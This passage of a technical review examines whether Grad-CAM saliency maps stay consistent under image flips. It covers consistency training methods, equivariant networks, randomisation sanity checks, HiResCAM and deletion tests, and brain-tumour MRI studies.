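where $q$ is the search score, $r^*$ the region that should win, and $\delta$ the margin by which it should win. A second penalty applies if the selected regions of the flipped photograph do not reach the stopping score. The method skips images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and images that need a large area to reach the threshold.

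This penalty acts on the network's outputs for partly hidden images, so it needs no gradients of gradients. Training ViT-B with it for one pass through ImageNet took 5.4 hours, the same as with CGC and about twice the 2.6 hours of ordinary training. It used 38.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 64.2 for CGC.

The main consistency results are for horizontal flips on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

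| Training method | Accuracy, ViT-B | Flip stability, ViT-B | Flip stability, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.60% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Composite images | 91.94% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CGC | 92.60% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 93.32% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The new method nearly doubled the consistency score and the two earlier methods did not improve it, but these scores do not measure Grad-CAM. For the transformers, Jiao and colleagues retrained the two earlier methods with Grad-ECLIP, another gradient-based method, in place of Grad-CAM. They then computed stability from the regions that LIMA selects, which favours the network trained on LIMA's selections. The result is weak evidence of how CGC affects the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50.

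The stability score also rewards small regions. It is the IoU of the regions selected before and after the flip, but if together they cover more than two thirds of the image, the IoU is multiplied by the uncovered share. For ViT-B, the average selected area was 55% of the image at baseline and 31% after the new training. Two randomly placed regions would score about 0.08 if each covered 55% of the image and about 0.18 if each covered 31%. Most of the rise in ViT-B's score from 0.14 to 0.27 could therefore come from the smaller area.

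The penalty for large regions may even reverse the ranking. If every pair of regions had the average size, a baseline score of 0.14 would correspond to an IoU of about 0.51 before the penalty, while the new method's score would stay at 0.27 because no penalty would apply. This estimate is rough because real regions vary in size. Reporting the plain IoU would settle the question.

The preprint also contains unfinished editorial remarks, including a note that a metric name "must be inserted after it is verified" and another that quantitative support for a claim about stable evidence still "should be supplied". The preprint lists average areas of 24% and 37% for what appears to be the same ViT-B model on ImageNet-100, in addition to the 31% on full ImageNet. These figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

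### Building the symmetry into the network

An equivariant network has symmetric filters by design, so it need not learn them from transformed examples. For horizontal flips, the network stores each filter once and applies both the filter and its mirror image. For quarter turns, it applies each filter in four orientations. Later layers must treat the orientations alike, and the last layer gives partner channels the same weight for each class. The two conditions from the third section then hold by construction, so the Grad-CAM map flips or rotates with the image.

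In the head-and-tail example, the network would gain a mirrored head filter and a mirrored tail filter. The original head filter responds to the head with 1 and its mirrored copy responds with 0.5. After a flip, they swap values, so the head contributes 1.5 in both photographs, as does the tail. After rescaling, the map is the same as the averaged one, with equal values for the head and tail. But here the map is correct, because the new network gives them equal weight in both photographs.

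The design takes more computation because it applies every filter in four or eight orientations. It also usually needs training from scratch, since existing weights cannot simply be loaded into the new network. It is unsuitable for tasks where orientation matters, such as telling a handwritten 6 from a 9.

The guarantee holds only if every layer respects the symmetry, and misaligned strides can break it, as the third section showed. Choosing an image size that aligns the strides removes this fault, but the map still cannot rotate exactly with the image at other angles.

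### Does the repair change the evidence or only the picture?

Averaging the maps changes only the heatmap, unless the user also averages the predictions. Suppose a clinic runs the network on each scan and its mirror image, then uses the average of the two scores. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the averaged map, before the ReLU, divides that average score among the regions, apart from a constant. In the head-and-tail example, the average score is 1.5, and the head and tail each account for 0.75. The averaged map is therefore correct for the averaged prediction, though it was wrong for the single network. This approach requires running the network twice per scan.

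Retraining changes the network's weights, but it is harder to establish whether it also changes the evidence the network uses. If the network has stopped using the background, other attribution methods should also show less background. The table gives the share of the map inside the object's box on ImageNet, before and after retraining. The first row comes from the two papers on Grad-CAM consistency. For their second method, Pillai and colleagues used c-MWP, which traces the class score back through the network.

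| Training method and network | Measured with the training method's own maps | Measured with other maps |
|---|---|---|
| Composite images, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM: 54.8% to 59.4% | c-MWP: 74.8% to 75.1% |
| CGC, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM: 54.8% to 71.8% | c-MWP: 74.8% to 75.5% |
| Jiao and colleagues, ViT-B | LIMA: 55.1% to 68.3% | Grad-ECLIP: 74.0% to 75.0% |

In all three cases, the improvement almost disappears when the maps come from a method that was not used in training. These other maps started from a higher share, which left less room to improve, but they were still far from 100%. The composite-image method was an exception on MS COCO, where Pillai and Pirsiavash found a gain of 0.8 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 2.2 with c-MWP.

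A network can satisfy a penalty on Grad-CAM maps without changing which pixels it uses. For example, a last-layer cell over a bird can also respond to the beach around the bird. Training could move the beach's contribution into the bird's cells, so the map would look better even though the network still relied on the beach. The penalty also ignores evidence against the class, because the ReLU removes it from the map.

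A penalty on outputs, like the one Jiao and colleagues use, is harder to satisfy in this way because their training hides parts of the image itself. If this training makes the evidence the network uses more stable, the network should also recognise transformed images better. With it, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.65% to 68.34% for rotated photographs and from 75.82% to 76.67% for reduced ones. ConvNeXt-B gained 0.82 percentage points on reduced photographs but lost 0.16 on rotated ones. These effects are small and mixed, so any change in the evidence was probably small and mixed too.

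Building symmetry into the network is the clearest way to make the map more consistent, because the network then has to process the same evidence in the same way in every orientation the design covers. This does not ensure that the network uses better evidence, and it may still recognise gulls from the beach in the background.

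## Does a consistent map show what the model used?

A map can follow an object through every flip and still fail to show what the network used. Akter and colleagues distinguish consistency from localisation and faithfulness. Localisation means the map falls on a region a person has outlined, such as a tumour, while a map is faithful if altering the regions it marks as important changes the network's output.

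Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a gull sits on a post at the right edge of a beach photograph, and the network recognises gulls from sand in the bottom left corner. After a flip, that corner contains different sand, and the network uses that instead.

| Map | Consistent? | On the gull? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always marks the centre of the picture | Yes | No | No |
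| Marks the gull's head in the original and its tail in the flipped copy | No | Yes | No |
| Marks the bottom left corner of both pictures | No | No | Yes |

The central map would look the same for any photograph and any network.

### Randomising the network

If a map depends on what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from output to input, and compared each new map with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

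Grad-CAM and raw gradients passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed as the network lost what it had learned. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using a network.

However, whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test depends partly on how similarity is measured. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet network, stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of the two methods that failed. But *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports an SSIM of only 0.024 between the Grad-CAM maps of one tumour scan before and after randomisation.

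Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons not to rank methods by such scores. One is that a method that drew a fresh random map each time would wrongly seem highly sensitive to the network, because SSIM depends on the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero for random noise.

The other is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The lower layers still produce the same activations, and the largest of these will probably contribute most, whatever random weights lie above them. Their formula gives a group of activations only about a 3% chance of contributing more than an equal number of activations ten times as large. If only the layers above Grad-CAM's feature maps are randomised, the new heatmap is a different mixture of the same patterns.

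Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. In their experiments, Guided Backprop did badly on the test but clearly beat raw gradients when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the prediction. They did not test Grad-CAM.

The choice of task can also reverse the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so even an untrained network may highlight it. They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by one of the two. The trained network's maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both. This held for both raw gradients and Guided Backprop, so Guided Backprop passed the test.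 Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to separate useful methods from poor ones.

*An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* used simulated recordings of the brain's electrical activity, for which the correct explanation was known. Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ came close to the true pattern across the scalp, but their maps changed little when the labels were randomised. Grad-CAM did well on both tests, although its accuracy fell faster than that of other methods as noise increased.

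*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, still lists randomisation as a test of fidelity. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* calls passing this test "a weak guarantee". Its maps, which combine gradients and activations, bore almost no resemblance to the originals after randomisation. This shows that the maps depended on the trained network, but not that they highlighted the lesions.

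### What averaging the gradients can hide

A Grad-CAM heatmap can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong place. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this fault to the averaging of gradients. For example, if a feature map has two cells, both with the value 2, and the class score is a weighted sum of them with gradients of 1 and −0.5, the first cell adds 2 to the score and the second subtracts 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and gives both cells a value of 0.5, so the heatmap highlights the second cell as much as the first, even though the second lowered the score.

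Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching cells. If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the values in the HiResCAM map add up to the class score, apart from the bias.

Averaging can also make a map look consistent when the network's evidence has changed. As the third section showed, if a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps in the worked example, the Grad-CAM map flips exactly with the photograph even though the class score changes. The table compares that map with each cell's actual contribution to the score. All values are before the ReLU, and those for the flipped photograph have been flipped back.

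| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, both photographs | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Actual contributions, original | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.6 | 1.8 |
| Actual contributions, flipped copy | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

In the original photograph, the top left cell provides nearly all the support for the class. In the flipped copy, the two top cells provide almost equal support. The two Grad-CAM maps match perfectly, so they don't show this change. The HiResCAM maps would differ and show it correctly.

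This fault cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, DenseNet or GoogLeNet, where all cells of a feature map have the same gradient, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. In a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to show what the model used. Even in a ResNet, the guarantee applies to cells of the last feature maps, not to the pixels beneath them.

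To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling and trained them on PASCAL VOC photographs. On ResNet-34, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the actual contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition.

Yet Grad-CAM located the objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its mean IoU with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% on ResNet-34 and 29.4% on DenseNet-121, while HiResCAM's was 29.1% and 28.9%. Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps and judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to measure whether a map is correct. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and has a low IoU with the train.

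In selected chest CT scans where a network detected lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor looking at the Grad-CAM heatmaps could wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall.

### Deleting and restoring parts of the image

Researchers test whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output by altering them and measuring the change. The deletion test removes pixels in order, from most to least highlighted, and records the class probability along the way. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early and the area should be small.

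For example, suppose a map ranks four equal regions, and removing them in turn lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.275. With a poorer ranking, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. A third measure, iterative removal of features (IROF), removes patches of neighbouring pixels in order of their average importance, and a higher score is better.

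All three tests feed the network unnatural images. A grey hole in a brain scan has sharp edges that no real scan contains, and the probability may fall because of those edges rather than the missing tissue. The result also depends on what fills the hole. Binder and colleagues filled it with blurred copies of the removed patches, which keep the colours but not the texture, and they acknowledge that the resulting images are still partly implausible.

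Comparing two networks is harder still. If one network keeps higher probabilities on damaged images in general, both of its curves rise, which improves its insertion score and worsens its deletion score even if its maps are no better or worse than the other network's.

Running the same tests on uninformative maps would help to show whether a consistent map reflects what the model used. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, a study of a congenital heart defect, compares Grad-CAM maps with random maps of the same resolution and with a blob of matching width in the centre of the image. The centred blob is an important control because the scans had already been cropped around the heart, so almost any central hot spot would look plausible.

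### Consistency training on brain scans

Akter and colleagues measured localisation and faithfulness separately after training a network for consistency. They trained two versions of a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One used ordinary training, and the other used CGC, which adds a penalty for mismatched Grad-CAM maps. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test images.

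The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups for two measures of localisation. Pointing accuracy is the share of images in which the map's highest point lies inside the tumour outline drawn by radiologists. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total relevance that lies inside the outline.

| Measure | Better | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | Higher | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
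| Pointing accuracy | Higher | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass | Higher | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation measures improved for all three tumour types, although the map's highest point still missed the tumour in 64% of images. Among the faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion worsened and IROF did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as evidence of better faithfulness.

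The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which could happen simply because the CGC network kept higher probabilities on damaged scans. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, both scores fell, insertion from 0.96 to 0.90 and deletion from 0.69 to 0.41. A general change in how the network responds to damaged scans could also explain these drops. Akter and colleagues do not report a control with uninformative maps, so the cause remains uncertain. The overall differences are also smaller than the variation between patient groups.

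The ordinary network's deletion score of 0.69 for meningiomas shows how hard these tests are to interpret. The probability of meningioma stayed high through much of the deletion, perhaps because the maps missed the important pixels. But the network must assign even a nearly blank scan to one of three tumour types, and it may favour meningioma for such scans.

A map can miss the tumour and still show what the network used. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was 94.87% accurate, but the map's highest point fell on the tumour in only 7.13% of images. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted without the tumour, from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. If the network used such clues, a faithful map would highlight them. Averaging the gradients is unlikely to explain the misses, since Grad-CAM came from the last stage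 of a ResNet-50. Small tumours are also harder to hit, and a completely even map would have a relevance mass equal to the tumour's share of the image area.

Akter and colleagues show selected maps of flipped scans, in which the CGC maps look more alike, but they did not measure consistency. Their results show that localisation can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but not whether more consistent maps are more faithful. To answer that question, a study would need to report both consistency under flips and faithfulness for the same networks, and to test more than the one dataset, network type and random seed that Akter and colleagues used.

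### Localisation and stability in other studies

Akter and colleagues also cite earlier medical imaging studies that found large differences between explanation methods and limited agreement with regions that experts marked. Some results are much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a pointing accuracy of 0.91 and a mean IoU of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images.

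In the same study, three radiologists were 96.7% accurate without the maps and 99.9% accurate with them. However, they saw each scan first without its map, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scan a second time. Neither result shows that the network relied on the highlighted tissue.

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) set out to measure localisation, faithfulness and consistency together. The study used five networks and 1,190 lung CT slices from 110 patients. The networks' classification accuracy ranged from 83% to 89%. The study's consistency measure compares maps from networks trained with different random seeds, not maps from before and after a flip.

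Panboonyuen defines a formula for each property but reports no scores from the formulas, only classification results and a discussion of ten sample scans. The abstract says Grad-CAM is much less faithful on the vision transformer, while the discussion says the transformer had the most precise localisation. Both could be true, because faithfulness and localisation are different properties, but the study has no figures to support either claim. The localisation formula also divides the overlap between the map and the tumour by the tumour's area alone, so a map that covered the whole scan would get a perfect score.

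*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used Grad-CAM and two other methods to measure agreement between networks that predicted how authentic people would judge AI-generated images to be. Among the successful networks, maps were typically stable across random seeds within one design but agreed only weakly between designs, even when the designs predicted the ratings about equally well. A map that stays the same after retraining may therefore reflect the network's design more than the features people respond to.

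### Inconsistency as a warning

A failed consistency check shows that the map is unfaithful, that the network uses different evidence in the two images, or both, provided that the mismatch is larger than the coarse grid and interpolation would cause on their own. A successful check does not show what the network used, because a central blob, a stable reliance on the background or averaged gradients can all produce matching maps.

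Adebayo and colleagues treat their randomisation tests the same way. They reject a method for tasks that depend on the trained network if the method's maps are not sensitive to that network, but they do not treat passing as proof that the maps are right.

An inconsistent map can still be accurate. In the earlier owl example, the map moved from one wing to the other because the network had switched to using the other wing. The inconsistency is still a useful warning that the network's evidence depends on which way the photograph faces. It proves that the method is at fault only in special cases, such as the shift that Kindermans and colleagues built, where the network's internal computation is known to be the same for both images.

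To find out which assumption failed, a researcher can blur each region highlighted in either map, in both images, and compare how much the class score falls. Suppose the map moves from a dog's head to its tail after a flip. If blurring the head lowers the score most in the original and blurring the tail lowers it most in the flipped copy, the network probably relied on different parts of the dog and both maps are right. If blurring the head lowers the score most in both images, the second map is probably wrong. Blurred images are unnatural, but the same network processes the same alterations in both orientations, so this comparison is fairer than one between two different networks.
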